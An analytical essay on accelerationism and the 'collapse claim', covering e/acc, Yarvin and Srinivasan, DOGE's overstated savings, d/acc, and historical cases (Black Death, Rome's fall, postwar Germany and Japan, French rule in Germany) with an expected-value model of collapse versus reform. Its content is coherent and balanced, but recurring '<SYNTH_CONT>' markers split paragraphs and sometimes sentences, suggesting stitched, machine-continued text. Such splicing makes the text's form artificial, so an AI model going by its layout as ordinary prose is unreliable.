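The ozone layer is a better test, and the result is mixed. Chemical companies developed substitutes for the gases that were destroying it, but governments had to agree in Montreal in 1987 to phase out the old gases. The Nordhaus estimate isn't evidence either way, because it covers only how inventors and customers divide the gains and leaves out damage to third parties.

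### What they want to break

Both texts make the speed claim and a version of the disruption claim. Andreessen lists his enemies, including bureaucracy, monopoly, universities cut off from the real world, and the precautionary principle, which holds back a technology until somebody shows it to be safe. He describes once energetic, truth-seeking institutions as now "compromised and corroded and collapsing". Verdon argues that a rigid system breaks down when the world changes quickly, while one that keeps experimenting can adapt.

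Neither man hopes for a general collapse. In the manifesto, societies collapse when they stop growing. Andreessen rejects both utopia and apocalypse, says that change "only happens on the margin", and sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, has described e/acc as nonpartisan and himself as a moderate Democrat. In *Effective Accelerationism*, Xenogothic (2023) found this very funny, having always thought of e/acc as accelerationism for centrists.

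Verdon himself gives a reason against the collapse claim. He said on Manifold that companies adapt well because the dysfunctional ones fail, and that governments adapt badly because they face no such selection. He does not propose letting countries fail in the same way, since that "would be devastating for people in that country". Creative destruction produces something new only if the survivors can move elsewhere, and most people can't when a whole country fails.

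A footnote to the *Notes* suggests that many small states with different rules could get around this by competing for members and money, and the workable models would spread. Verdon and bayeslord took the idea from Balaji Srinivasan, an investor who wants people to leave existing states. Curtis Yarvin, the blogger whose idea of states run like companies Land adopted, wants to replace existing states instead.

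### Reboot and exit

In a 2012 talk, Yarvin set out a plan to reboot the American government. The first step is to retire all government employees, which he abbreviated as RAGE. A chief executive with undivided authority then takes over, and Yarvin told his audience that Americans would have to get over their fear of dictators. In *Patchwork*, a series of essays from 2008, he says he would like this to lead to tens of thousands of states, each run as a company and competing for residents. Owners who treated their residents badly would lose them, and lose money as a result.

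Yarvin wants to end a regime while keeping order. His chief executive would need an army and a police force that obey from the first day, so the plan can't start from a power vacuum. Like a shop's customers, residents would have no vote and could protect themselves only by leaving, but a state with its own army can stop them. Yarvin relies on the owners to see that holding residents captive would be bad for business, but many slave plantations were profitable.

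Srinivasan's book *The Network State* (2022) proposes a way to found new states without overthrowing any government. An online community with a shared purpose learns to act together, raises money, buys pieces of land around the world and links them digitally. It publishes a census of its members, income and property, and seeks diplomatic recognition from existing states once it is large enough. Each of these steps depends on institutions that a collapse would destroy, such as land registries, payment systems and governments able to grant recognition.

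Srinivasan's book does forecast disorder, with America sliding towards anarchy, China under total control, and new communities offering a better alternative to both. This is closer to the collapse claim than anything in Andreessen's or Verdon's writing, but Srinivasan presents the disorder as a danger to prepare for.

Toscano (2026) is much harsher in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, calling Srinivasan's plan for the San Francisco Bay Area an "apartheid network state". In using that label, Toscano assumes the worst about who would get in. But even on a generous reading of the plan, it is unclear what would happen to people who can't afford to join and who stay behind in a state that has lost some of its richest taxpayers.

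### The Department of Government Efficiency

In January 2025 the United States tried something that resembled the first half of Yarvin's plan. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on his first day back in office, and Elon Musk led it until May. Several investors had welcomed the idea of Musk auditing the government, and Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism after the election. DOGE cancelled contracts and grants, ended leases and pushed out civil servants. According to the Daily Beast, DOGE counted more than 29,000 cuts.

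Musk first promised to save $2 trillion, but the target fell to $1 trillion and then to $150 billion, according to The Independent's *DOGE promised to cut government spending*. DOGE published its results on a website called the Wall of Receipts, but by April 2025 the receipts covered only about 30 per cent of the savings it claimed (Fortune, 2025). The largest entry had already shrunk from $8 billion to $8 million after the vendor pointed out a probable clerical error.

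The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found in *DOGE WALL OF RECEIPTS* (2026) that DOGE's website overstated savings from leases by more than $80 million. DOGE couldn't supply enough information to verify 96 per cent of the savings it reported from cancelled grants, according to ABC30's *DOGE’s claim of $110B in savings was vastly inflated* (2026). The GAO also examined 21 defence and health contracts on which DOGE claimed $7.5 billion in savings. The Preamble describes one that accounted for $1.7 billion of that total, although nobody had ended the contract or reduced its scope or value.

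DOGE's defenders can point out that the same GAO audit found real savings in some of the 21 contracts. The savings from changing a contract are also hard to calculate, even for honest accountants. Techdirt's *Musk Promised To Cut $2 Trillion. Government Spending Went Up Instead* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis showing that spending, excluding interest, rose by $220 billion, or 4 per cent, in fiscal 2025. According to the same analysis, some savings from resignations are expected to arrive a year later. Total spending is a poor measure of DOGE in any case. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in The Independent that only Congress can cut the largest programmes, so DOGE could never have reduced the total by much. That helps explain why spending didn't fall, but it is a weaker excuse for Musk's promise to cut $2 trillion.

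The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on the federal workforce, estimated the cost of paid leave, rehiring and lost productivity at about $135 billion, a figure Rude Vulture takes from CBS. The estimate is rough, and lost productivity is hard to price, but it is larger than the savings listed on the website.

Many of the cuts fell on small businesses, local service providers and recipients of foreign aid. The administration cancelled most of the programmes of USAID, the American aid agency, and closed it in July 2025. In *The Lancet* that summer, Cavalcanti and colleagues projected that the loss of its funding could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. They modelled that figure on the assumption that the cuts last, so the true toll could be much lower. Even a small fraction of those deaths would outweigh the savings that auditors could confirm.

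DOGE is only one case, and nobody had designed replacements for what it removed, so it doesn't refute every version of the disruption claim. But it is awkward for e/acc in particular, because the *Notes* warn against sudden interventions from the top by people with crude models of a complex system. DOGE fits that description fairly well, since it was a small team in Washington that cancelled thousands of grants in a few months and couldn't afterwards document what it had saved.

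### Choosing a direction

In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023) accepts most of the case for speed. He points to a century of rising life expectancy in which even the world wars appear as brief dips, and concludes that a decade's delay would do great harm. But he disagrees about how to choose which technologies to develop. He thinks some reliably make the world better and others don't, and that pursuing profit won't lead people to the right ones.

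His alternative, d/acc, prioritises defensive technology, which protects against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation. The "d" can also stand for decentralised or differential. Cleaner air in a school, for instance, also protects families who don't pay for it, so a market will supply too little of it.

Verdon replies to people who want to steer progress that society is too complex for anyone to predict, and that by suppressing variety they lose the rare discoveries that matter most. This argument is stronger against a planner who bans whole branches of research than against someone who pays for air filters and leaves the rest alone. The two men debated the question on a podcast presented in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Despite their different labels, both want to prevent any one group from controlling the most powerful AI.

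O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object to the markets themselves in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They worry less about e/acc's faith in technology than about its wish to manage twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system. They argue that an economy devoted to endless growth will produce AI that pursues growth to the detriment of people and the planet. They propose capping resource use, treating AI as a commons, and favoring AI tools over systems that act on their own.

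Their point about incentives is sound, because a company racing its rivals has reason to skimp on safety. Their claim that developers would be training AI to pursue exponential growth needs more support. Developers train models to do tasks that customers pay for, and that process could produce a harmful goal even in an economy that wasn't growing. The charge that accelerationists neglect social innovation fits Andreessen better than Srinivasan, whose proposals are mostly social innovations.

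### Where the movement stands

By mid-2026 Verdon thought e/acc had won, "at least for now". He supported the Trump administration's approach to AI, which he saw as leaning towards deregulation. He had once wanted pure decentralisation but now accepted that some central decisions were necessary, provided they were few and simple, like a central bank setting one interest rate. He could imagine some regulation of AI, but preferred none until people understood the technology better.

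He was also pleased with Musk, whose pitch to SpaceX investors he called "straight up e/acc gospel". Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes the same pitch with dismay. The pitch relies partly on the promise that AI will soon surpass human intelligence. Maréchal traces that promise to a belief that such an AI could solve all of humanity's problems, which would make building it quickly a moral duty. Maréchal calls this speculative hype, which is a reasonable description of a machine that solves everything but a much riskier judgment about how capable AI will become.

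### Could success break capitalism?

Lu Zhoulai, a professor at China's National Innovation Institute, thinks the movement's success may destroy capitalism, the system it celebrates. Lu (2026), in *AI技术加速，可能成为资本主义完美的爆破点* ("The acceleration of AI technology may become capitalism's perfect blasting point"), starts from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's theory that new technology renews capitalism by destroying old industries. Railways and electricity each brought a speculative boom and sharp inequality, then a crisis in which institutions adapted, and finally a broad expansion.

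Lu sees two reasons why AI may not reach the last stage. First, railways took decades to build, which gave laws and unions time to catch up, whereas a few American companies took control of the leading AI models, chips and data within years. Second, earlier technologies eventually raised wages, while AI shifts income from workers to owners. Measured output then rises but consumers have less to spend, a condition Lu calls "ghost GDP". The companies also acquire some of the powers of states, and seek to set their own rules in some towns. Right-wing accelerationists would then bring about the crisis that Lu thinks left-wing accelerationists had hoped for.

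That reading makes Srnicek and Williams more eager for crisis than they were, since they wanted to take over capitalism's machinery. The economic argument is stronger, but it depends on the monopoly lasting, and Lu's own figures give reason to doubt that it will. The United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, yet by February 2026 Chinese models had led global usage for several weeks and supplied more than half of the world market for exported AI output. If a buyer in Brazil or Ohio can switch to a cheap Chinese model, American companies will find it hard to keep charging monopoly prices. Competition would weaken only half of the argument, though, because cheap AI could still push wages down.

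Lu blames acceleration driven by profit and monopoly, and suggests that collapse may be capitalism's fate, but does not recommend hastening it. Lu's alternative is China, where the state directs AI towards industry, security and social stability and has more tools for absorbing the shock. China built that system before any American crisis, so it is weak evidence of what Americans could build after one.

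## What would have to be true for collapse to bring something better?

People who hope for a collapse seldom set out their reasons step by step. Their case needs five premises:

1. The present order blocks improvement.
2. Nobody can remove the block by reform.
3. A collapse would remove it without destroying what a better order needs.
4. People with better aims would win the contest that follows.
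5. The gain would last, and would outweigh the harm.

Economists and political scientists have provided much of the support for these five premises, usually while arguing for something else. The conclusion depends on all five being true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

### How a stable country gets stuck

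The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) why stability might be bad for growth. A farmer gains from a subsidy whether or not he campaigned for it, so he is better off leaving the campaign to his neighbours, who are better off leaving it to him. Econlib, an online economics library, describes how the Illinois Farm Bureau got around this problem by offering farmers cheap car insurance, with lobbying as a sideline. Groups need time to find such incentives, and Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) quotes the implication that stable societies accumulate more of these groups over time.

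Each group asks for something fairly small. Steel producers win a limit on imports, everyone who uses steel pays more, and tyre makers notice and ask for the same. The groups also must bargain among their own members before agreeing to anything, which slows every decision that involves them.

A lobby can do great damage to a country because its members bear so little of the loss. Suppose they earn 1 per cent of the national income, and so bear about 1 per cent of any loss to the country. A privilege worth $1 million to them is worth having even if it costs the country $99 million. If they earned a third of the national income, the same privilege would leave them worse off once it cost the country more than $3 million.

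Olson predicted that if a dictatorship or an occupying army had destroyed a country's lobbies, the country would grow quickly "after a free and stable legal order is established". His main examples were Germany and Japan after 1945. According to Prospect's *Good government*, he thought their advantage came from building on ruined institutions, not ruined cities. Critics dispute that explanation of the two recoveries. Even if it is right, the theory requires a working legal order to follow the destruction of the lobbies, and in Germany and Japan foreign armies helped to bring about both.

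This is the nearest that mainstream economics comes to the collapse claim, but Olson also described gentler ways out. Sweden stayed out of the war, kept its lobbies and still grew well. He put this down to the lobbies' size. Nearly all unionised manual workers belonged to one organisation, so a greedy policy would hurt its own members. The explanation looks a little convenient, because it lets the theory fit a country that kept its lobbies as well as those that lost them. Free trade also weakens lobbies by exposing them to foreign competitors. After Japan's change of regime in 1867–68, Western governments held its tariffs to 5 per cent, and Olson said the Japanese profited from this humiliation.

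### Is reform hopeless?

In 1776, Adam Smith wrote that expecting free trade in Britain was as absurd as expecting a utopia, because private interests would "irresistibly oppose it". Friedman and Friedman (1989) point out in *The Tide in the Affairs of Men* that he was wrong. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, and by 1874 Britain had given up its remaining protective tariffs. Over about a century, its civil service also went from being known for corruption to being known for honesty.

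People impatient with reform can fairly say that seventy years is a long time to wait for cheaper bread. Milton and Rose Friedman also think the Napoleonic Wars were the crisis that helped Adam Smith's ideas along, but Parliament, the courts and the Bank of England survived those wars intact.

Institutions can also change gradually. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) mentions three ways this happens that other political scientists have studied. In layering, legislators add new rules alongside the old ones, as when a government introduces private pensions in addition to the state scheme. In conversion, people use an existing institution for a new purpose. In drift, the rules stay the same while conditions change, which can make people worse off, as when nobody raises the minimum wage and it buys less each year.

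In *Creative Destruction*, Schumpeter (1950) used the phrase for a process inside a functioning economy, though it is the one people most often borrow to make collapse sound productive. He imagined a neighbourhood of small shops that avoid competing on price. Adding more such shops won't help customers and may even push prices up, because each shop then has fewer sales to live on. The department store, the mail-order house and the supermarket eventually break the arrangement. This may ruin the shopkeepers, but the police still respond to robberies.

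Schumpeter wrote that wars and revolutions often affect industrial change but are not its "prime movers". He saw no point in preserving a dying industry indefinitely, but he wanted an "orderly retreat" because a crash can spread and turn into a depression. He defended some restrictions on competition, comparing them to the brakes that allow cars to travel faster. He predicted that capitalism would end, but said this did not mean he wanted it to. Econlib's *Joseph Alois Schumpeter* quotes his comparison to a doctor, who can predict a patient's death without desiring it.

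The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt modeled creative destruction mathematically in 1992, and shared the 2025 economics prize with the historian Joel Mokyr. In its announcement, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) warned that established companies and interest groups will block innovation unless societies manage the conflicts it creates. The Academy agrees with Olson that these groups block innovation, but a general collapse would also remove the means of managing the conflicts.

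### What a crisis can do

Milton Friedman wrote in a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that what people do then depends on the ideas "lying around". If a perceived crisis is enough, an actual collapse isn't necessary. The economist Edward Lopez goes further. In *Placing Milton Friedman's Famous Crisis Comment in Context*, published in Carolina Journal, he argues that Friedman did not mean reform was impossible without a crisis. The 1989 essay partly supports Lopez, since it describes gradual change as always going on but major change as seldom happening except in a crisis.

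Both American crises in the essay happened under a functioning government. States had been founding banks and building canals, and many government enterprises went bankrupt in the panic of 1837. Those failures led Americans to favour leaving business alone. The Great Depression led them to favour a larger role for government. Federal spending rose from 3.2 per cent of national income in 1929 to roughly 30 per cent by the 1980s. The Socialist Party won less than 1 per cent of the presidential vote in 1928, but by 1980 almost every economic proposal in its 1928 platform was law.

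The Friedmans spent their careers opposing that second change, so it is an awkward precedent for anyone who expects a crisis to favour good ideas. On their account, a crisis favours ideas that people have already developed and spread. In a general breakdown, those would include the ideas of the militant accelerationists.

Political scientists call such openings critical junctures. Capoccia and Kelemen define one as a fairly short period when people's choices are much more likely to affect an outcome than before or after. Economic, cultural and organisational constraints loosen, leaders have more options, and their choice becomes hard to reverse. This supports the hope that a break with the past can achieve what decades of ordinary politics could not.

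Research on critical junctures, periods when major change is unusually possible, gives little reason to want everything to break at once. A country's party system can be open to change while its constitution is not, and a single institution can reach a critical juncture in otherwise settled times. The old order may also come back. Capoccia and Kelemen criticise scholars who study only the crises that led to change, since this leaves out cases where change was possible but did not happen, such as the European democracies that survived serious threats between the world wars. They also expect constraints to re-emerge the longer a juncture lasts, so thirty years of disorder would not leave anyone free to redesign society for all thirty.

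### Crashes and golden ages

Carlota Perez, who studies how technology and finance shape economies, describes the historical pattern that comes closest to suggesting that better times follow a disaster. In *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, she counts five technological revolutions, from the machines and canals of the 1770s to the information technology of the 1970s. Her cycle, much like the one in Lu Zhoulai's account of railways and electricity, runs from a speculative boom through a crash to a broad expansion. She calls the troubled period after the crash the turning point, and the expansion, if it comes, a golden age, as in the boom after the Second World War. Turning points have lasted from two to 17 years and golden ages about 30, according to strategy+business' *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age*.

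In this cycle, a financial boom collapses. Perez thinks the state has to work well afterwards, because markets cannot start a golden age alone. She also denies that the golden age is automatic. Hitler, Stalin and the Western democracies all had mass-production technology, but used it very differently.

Perez's pattern has become hard to date. According to Stratechery, a technology newsletter, the introduction to her 2002 book treats the dotcom crash as the turning point of the information revolution. In 2019 she wrote that there had been two frenzies and no golden age yet, and compared the present to the 1930s. She now counts AI as the revolution's third wave and concedes that the process has lasted much longer this time. If the turning point began with the dotcom crash in 2000, it has already lasted longer than the previous maximum of 17 years. Because the golden age can come this late,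 the pattern is not much use to someone deciding whether to welcome a crash.

The crash may not be necessary for learning either. The New Atlantis contrasts Perez's sequence, in which reflection follows the collapse of a bubble, with AI, where some of the people building it started worrying about its harms before any collapse.

### What would survive, and who would win

Olson made the best economic argument for the collapse claim in 1982, and later made one of the best arguments against it. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) reasoned that people have little reason to plant crops that anyone can steal. Anarchy would therefore destroy most of the steel industry along with its lobby. Mokyr's work suggests that scientific knowledge would also have to survive for a better order to emerge, because he found that growth could sustain itself only once people knew why their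 methods worked.

Olson also doubted that people could create a new order just by agreeing on one. In a band of 50 or 100 people, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefits of peace, so it has good reason to help maintain it. In a country of a million, someone who takes a risk for public order bears all of that risk but gets only about a millionth of the benefit. Olson concluded that large societies normally get their governments from whoever can organise "the greatest capacity for violence". Having good aims doesn't give people that capacity, though some people with good aims may have it.

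His work also allows for a more hopeful outcome. If the groups that overthrow an autocrat are so evenly matched that none can expect to rule alone, they may settle for sharing power, and democracy can follow even if they aren't good people. This is probably the most promising route from breakdown to a better government, but it depends on a balance of forces that nobody planning a collapse could count on.

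Whoever wins, some of their decisions could last. *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (Collier and Collier, 1991) describes how major political transitions set some directions of change and close off others for years. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule for traffic in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe, where people still drive on the right. Bad rules can last too. If the winner is an autocrat, prosperity may not last even when the regime does. Olson thought autocracies rarely perform well economically for more than a generation, because a ruler who fears he will soon lose power has reason to seize whatever he can.

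### The sum

A simple formula shows how good the odds would have to be. Let p be the chance that a collapse leads to a lasting better order, and q the chance that it leads to a lasting worse one. In the remaining cases, society ends up about where it began. G is the gain from the better order, L is the loss from the worse one, and C is the cost of the collapse itself, which people pay whatever comes next. Finally, r is the chance that reform brings the same gain without a collapse. Collapse is worth it only if:

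pG − qL − C > rG

The unit can be a year of life at the present average level of wellbeing. If the better order raises wellbeing by 20 per cent for 50 years, G is 0.2 × 50, or 10. A worse order that lowers it by as much for as long makes L equal to 10 too. If the collapse cuts wellbeing by 30 per cent for ten years, C is 3. Give reform a one-in-five chance, so that r is 0.2. Then:

10p − 10q − 3 > 2, so p − q > 0.5

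If the chance of a lasting worse order is 20 per cent, the chance of a lasting better one must be above 70 per cent. A C of 3 is a low estimate of the harm from a societal collapse, since it assumes wellbeing is back to normal after a decade. Doubling C raises the required difference to 0.8. The calculation also treats the dead as part of an average, and whether anyone may impose such harm on others is a separate moral question.

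Someone who cares about distant descendants might say that 50 years is too short. Suppose the new order lasts 500 years instead. G and L rise to 100, while C stays at 3, so p − q has to exceed only 0.23. The reason is easier to see if G and L are equal and both sides are divided by G:

p − q > r + C/G

As the future gets longer, C/G shrinks towards zero, but r does not change. Even if the new order lasted for ever, p − q would still have to exceed 0.2. A long enough future can make almost any temporary suffering look small, but it also increases the value of a successful reform and the harm of a lasting tyranny.

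So the case for collapse depends heavily on pessimism about reform. If r is zero, the threshold over 500 years falls to 0.03, and a collapse need only be slightly more likely to end well than badly. A revolutionary could also object that reform never brings the whole gain. If it brings half, the 500-year threshold is 0.13, which is easier to meet, but good outcomes must still be clearly more likely than bad ones.

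Even someone who thinks the odds favour collapse has a reason to try reform first. If the value of collapse is V = pG − qL − C, then trying reform, and turning to collapse only if it fails, is worth rG + (1 − r)V. This is greater than V whenever reform has any chance of working, because V is always less than G. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.1 in the 50-year example, immediate collapse is worth 4 and trying reform first is worth 5.2. The calculation leaves out the harm from delay, which could be large if the present order is rapidly getting worse or if its rulers are using the time to make themselves impossible to remove.

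## When has breakdown left people better off?

After some of the worst disasters in history, the survivors or their descendants became richer, healthier or freer than people had been before. These cases are the strongest historical evidence for the collapse claim. How strongly each one supports it depends on who died, how long the gain took, how long it lasted, and whether it came from a power vacuum or from an organised power that filled it.

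### Wages after the Black Death

Plague reached Sicily in October 1347 and killed about 40 per cent of Europe's people in five years. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) describes it as a fairly pure shock to population, because it left land, tools and buildings intact. The death rate also varied almost at random between cities. Trento lost 80 per cent of its people and nearby Verona 45 per cent, and neither a city's size nor its trade predicts its losses. This makes it easier to separate the effects of the deaths from the effects of other events at the time.

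The plague left fewer people to work the same land, so each worker should have been worth more. In England, wages took a generation to reflect this. Crops rotted in the fields, prices jumped, and real wages fell by about 20 per cent in two years. A law of 1349 then capped wages, and it was effective for most of the 1350s. Farm wages did not clearly rise until the 1370s, but by the fifteenth century they averaged about 64 per cent more in real terms than before the plague. In Florence, the real wages of unskilled workers rose by 87 per cent between 1348 and 1350, but labourers in the nearby countryside, whose pay the authorities held down, became poorer.

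Daily wages may overstate the gain, because the records don't show how many days people worked. The number of weekday holidays in England rose from under 30 to about 40 a year, so workers may have taken some of their new wealth as leisure. The historian John Hatcher doubts this, arguing that an average farm labourer could never have found 250 days' work a year at the recorded wages. Jedwab and colleagues conclude that ordinary people did live better, but that some accounts of a golden age for workers are exaggerated.

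After the Black Death, English real wages rose until the middle of the fifteenth century, then fell as the population recovered. They began to grow permanently only in the seventeenth century, when trade was expanding. In northern Italy, wages fell from the sixteenth century until the nineteenth. Spain had plenty of land and too few people even before the plague, so the deaths mainly disrupted its farms and markets, and average income fell.

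Kings, courts and landlords survived the plague, so none of this happened in a power vacuum. Over the following centuries, European states became fewer and stronger. At least 363 European cities had Jewish communities before the plague, and Christians who blamed Jews for the disease killed or expelled half of those communities. In the Holy Roman Empire, the violence was worse in self-governing cities and lands ruled by bishops than under the emperor or the major secular princes. Jedwab and colleagues infer that, where there is no rule of law, minorities are safer under an autocrat and especially vulnerable when rivals are contesting power.

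### Where workers became less free

In 1300 about half of England's people were serfs, who owed labour or fines to a lord. By 1500 only a few thousand were. But in eastern Europe, landlords imposed serfdom or tightened it after 1500, and it lasted into the nineteenth century.

Jedwab and colleagues explain the difference partly with a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky. When workers are scarce, landlords gain more from holding them by force, but workers also have better places to escape to. An English serf in the 1370s could leave for a town, or for another landlord who needed workers and would not ask where he came from, while a Polish serf had few towns to choose from. Eastern rulers also tended to depend on their nobles for soldiers, and let them control the peasants in return. In either explanation, the outcome depended on conditions that the plague did not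 create, so nobody could have predicted from the number of deaths whether workers would end up freer.

In Egypt, survivors of the plague were probably worse off. European farmers relied on rain and could abandon their worst fields, but Egyptian farmers relied on irrigation works that needed about as much upkeep as before, with far fewer people to do it. The works decayed, floods damaged the harvest, and some farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs even harder. Borsch (2014), in *Subsisting or Succumbing?*, found that the wages of unskilled workers fell steeply from the 1300s to the 1400s and stayed very low. Pamuk and Shatzmiller, in *Plagues Wages and Economic Change*, are less pessimistic and put Egyptian wages above bare subsistence for most of the Middle Ages, but their figures also show real wages in Cairo falling for about a century after the plague.

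### Scheidel's catastrophes

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel generalised from cases like the Black Death. He studied inequality from prehistory to the present and found that nearly every large fall in it followed a war that mobilised a whole society, a violent revolution, the collapse of a state or a deadly epidemic.

Wealth inequality fell substantially after the Black Death, although the figures come from only a few regions. The richest tenth held 65 to 70 per cent of all wealth in the early fourteenth century and about half by 1450. In the twentieth century, the two world wars and the Great Depression cut the richest tenth's share from about 90 per cent to 60. The levelling after the plague lasted for several generations, until inequality began to rise again in the sixteenth century.

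Inequality can fall without making anyone better off. Suppose a lord has an income of 100 and ten peasants have 10 each. If a collapse leaves all eleven with 8, inequality disappears and everyone is poorer. Something similar happened in wartime Japan. Scheidel reports that the richest 1 per cent's share of all income fell from 19.9 per cent in 1938 to 6.4 per cent in 1945. By then the average Japanese income was about half its 1940 level.

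Scheidel also starts from the large falls in inequality and looks for their causes. This method can show that such falls seldom happened peacefully, but not how often a catastrophe helped the poor. To find that out, a historian would have to start from the catastrophes and count the ones that ended like Egypt's. Scheidel accepts that epidemics did not level incomes by themselves. According to Jedwab and colleagues, he thinks they did so only where markets in labour, land and capital worked, so that survivors could bargain. He ends the book by warning people who want more equality to be careful what they wish for.

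### Did people live better after Rome fell?

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, makes a more direct case in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). His "Goliaths" are states and empires in which a few people dominate the rest, by force if necessary. Early ones took grain, labour and soldiers from their subjects, and Kemp argues that many of those subjects lived better after the state fell. Most written accounts of collapse come from the elites it harmed, so he looks for other evidence. One of his main examples is that people grew taller after the fall of the western Roman Empire.

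Height is a reasonable measure of living standards, because children who are hungry or often ill grow less. A study of 1,021 skeletons from 74 sites in central Italy found that people were shorter in Roman times than either before or after. *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (2019), which uses skeletal data for some 10,000 people from all regions and periods of Roman history, found that health got worse until the first century AD and then improved. This timing is a problem for Kemp, because the western empire didn't fall until the fifth century. The improvement began roughly 400 years earlier, when Rome was close to the height of its power.

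Crowding may explain more about people's health than government does. According to *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire*, people were less healthy when the population was larger. A study of English skeletons, described in Antiquity's *New study confirms that Roman urbanism was bad for health* (2025), supports this, since health declined under Roman rule in the towns but not in the countryside. Townspeople faced new diseases, but they also faced new class divisions that kept some of them from getting what they needed, which is closer to Kemp's explanation. The British evidence is inconsistent, however, as another set of skeletons shows that the average height of men in England rose from 167 to 170 centimetres under the Romans.

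*The Backbone of Europe*, a survey of health over 2,000 years, found that ordinary people in the early Middle Ages were healthier than their descendants, even those of the nineteenth century. *People were healthier in the early Middle Ages than in later centuries* (2018) presents this as a correction to the idea of the Dark Ages, and it is a good one. But the finding compares early medieval people with later generations, so it can't show that the end of Roman rule made people better off.

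Bones are also an incomplete record of how people fared. Tiled roofs and well-made pottery became rare in much of the Roman west, and the city of Rome shrank from several hundred thousand people to a few tens of thousands. Some people died in wars and epidemics, and fewer were born. The survivors had more land each and fewer neighbours to catch diseases from, partly because of this loss of population.

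Kemp's strongest argument is probably about taxes. Germanic kings took over most of the western provinces, and over time they collected much less from the peasants than Roman officials had. If peasants gained from that, it was because a weaker power had replaced a stronger one.

### Germany and Japan after 1945

Olson thought that defeat and occupation had freed West Germany and Japan from their lobbies. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that between 1950 and 1973 income per head grew by about 5 per cent a year in West Germany and 8 per cent in Japan, compared with about 2.4 per cent in Britain, which had won the war and kept its lobbies.

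Catch-up growth would produce the same pattern. A country with ruined factories and skilled engineers can grow quickly by rebuilding, and a poor country can copy machines that richer countries have already invented. In 1950, West German income per head was a little over half of Britain's, and Japan's was little more than a quarter. West Germany also had an unusual supply of labour, because some 12 million refugees arrived in the Allied zones in the three years after the war.

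Portugal helps separate Olson's explanation from catch-up because it was poor but had no such upheaval. It stayed neutral in the war and kept the same dictatorship from 1933 to 1974. The regime organised producers into official guilds and made firms ask permission before entering many industries, which is close to what Olson thought would stifle an economy. Even so, Portuguese income per head grew by about 5.5 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973, slightly faster than West Germany's. A single country can't refute Olson, but Portugal's growth fits catch-up much better.

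Tests on larger samples have tended to support Olson. He found that American states that had joined the Union earlier grew more slowly in the 1960s and 1970s. The economist Kwang Choi reported in 1983 that, among 18 rich countries, those where lobbies had had longer to accumulate without interruption also grew more slowly. But the younger American states and the countries that war had disrupted were often poorer to begin with, so it is hard to separate the effect of having fewer lobbies from the effect of starting poorer. The American South fits Olson's argument poorly. It lost a war in 1865 and went through a military occupation, yet its income per head was about half the national average in 1880 and still about half in 1900.

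Even if Olson was right about Germany and Japan, collapse alone did not produce the improvement. In Japan, the American occupiers pushed through a land reform that cut the share of farmland worked by tenants from nearly half to about a tenth. The recovery began within a few years and has lasted. But the war had killed roughly 7 million Germans and 3 million Japanese, along with tens of millions of people in the countries Germany and Japan attacked.

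### French rule in Germany

Between the 1790s and 1815, French armies ruled much of western and northern Germany. They abolished many noble privileges and the guilds, which controlled who could practise a trade, and introduced a legal code that made people equal before the law. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) treats the occupation as a rare chance to test such reforms, because the French chose these territories for military and ideological reasons, not for their economic promise.

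"The Consequences of Radical Reform: The French Revolution" compares eight German territories occupied by the French with eleven others, using the share of people who lived in towns as a stand-in for prosperity. West of the Elbe, that share rose from 12 per cent in 1800 to 44 per cent in 1900 in the occupied territories, and from 8 to 36 per cent in the rest. In the paper's main estimate, 19 years of French rule added about 12 percentage points by 1900. There was no sign of a benefit in 1850, so anyone who was an adult during the occupation probably died before the benefit appeared.

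Acemoglu and colleagues found that the positive effect was statistically significant in only some of their calculations. They also caution that faster growth would not prove the reforms improved people's welfare overall, since the French imposed them by force and the occupation caused great suffering.

Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, think there was no such effect. They checked 57 dates for the adoption of reforms in each territory and corrected 31. For example, Acemoglu and colleagues had dated equality before the law in most unoccupied states to 1900, when Germany adopted a national code, although several southern states had established it in their constitutions around 1820. Using the original dates, the reforms had been in force by 1850 for an average of 32 years in the occupied territories, 16 in the unoccupied west and 25 in the east.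 The corrected averages are about 33, 28 and 32 years, so the regions differ too little for the timing of the reforms to explain much.

They also object that most of the occupations lasted only three to six years. They say 5 per cent of Germans lived under French rule for longer than that, but the population figures in their own table give about 14 per cent. They attribute the towns' growth to coal. Of the three territories that became major coal producers by 1900, two had been under French rule. Acemoglu and colleagues had left out one of those two, the Ruhr, and found that the estimated effect shrank only a little, but they kept the Rhineland, which had coal and 19 years of French rule.

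Later studies disagree as well. *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation* reports more than twice as many patents per person in the counties the French held longest as in counties they never occupied. Many of the longest-held counties were in the Rhineland. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, points out that the Rhineland was the most advanced part of what became Prussia before the French did much there. It already had export industries, and its peasants had nearly full rights over their land. When Edwards allowed for such regional differences in data on Prussian counties, he found no benefit from French rule. That makes the favourable result doubtful, though the reforms may still have helped in the Rhineland, where they lasted longest.

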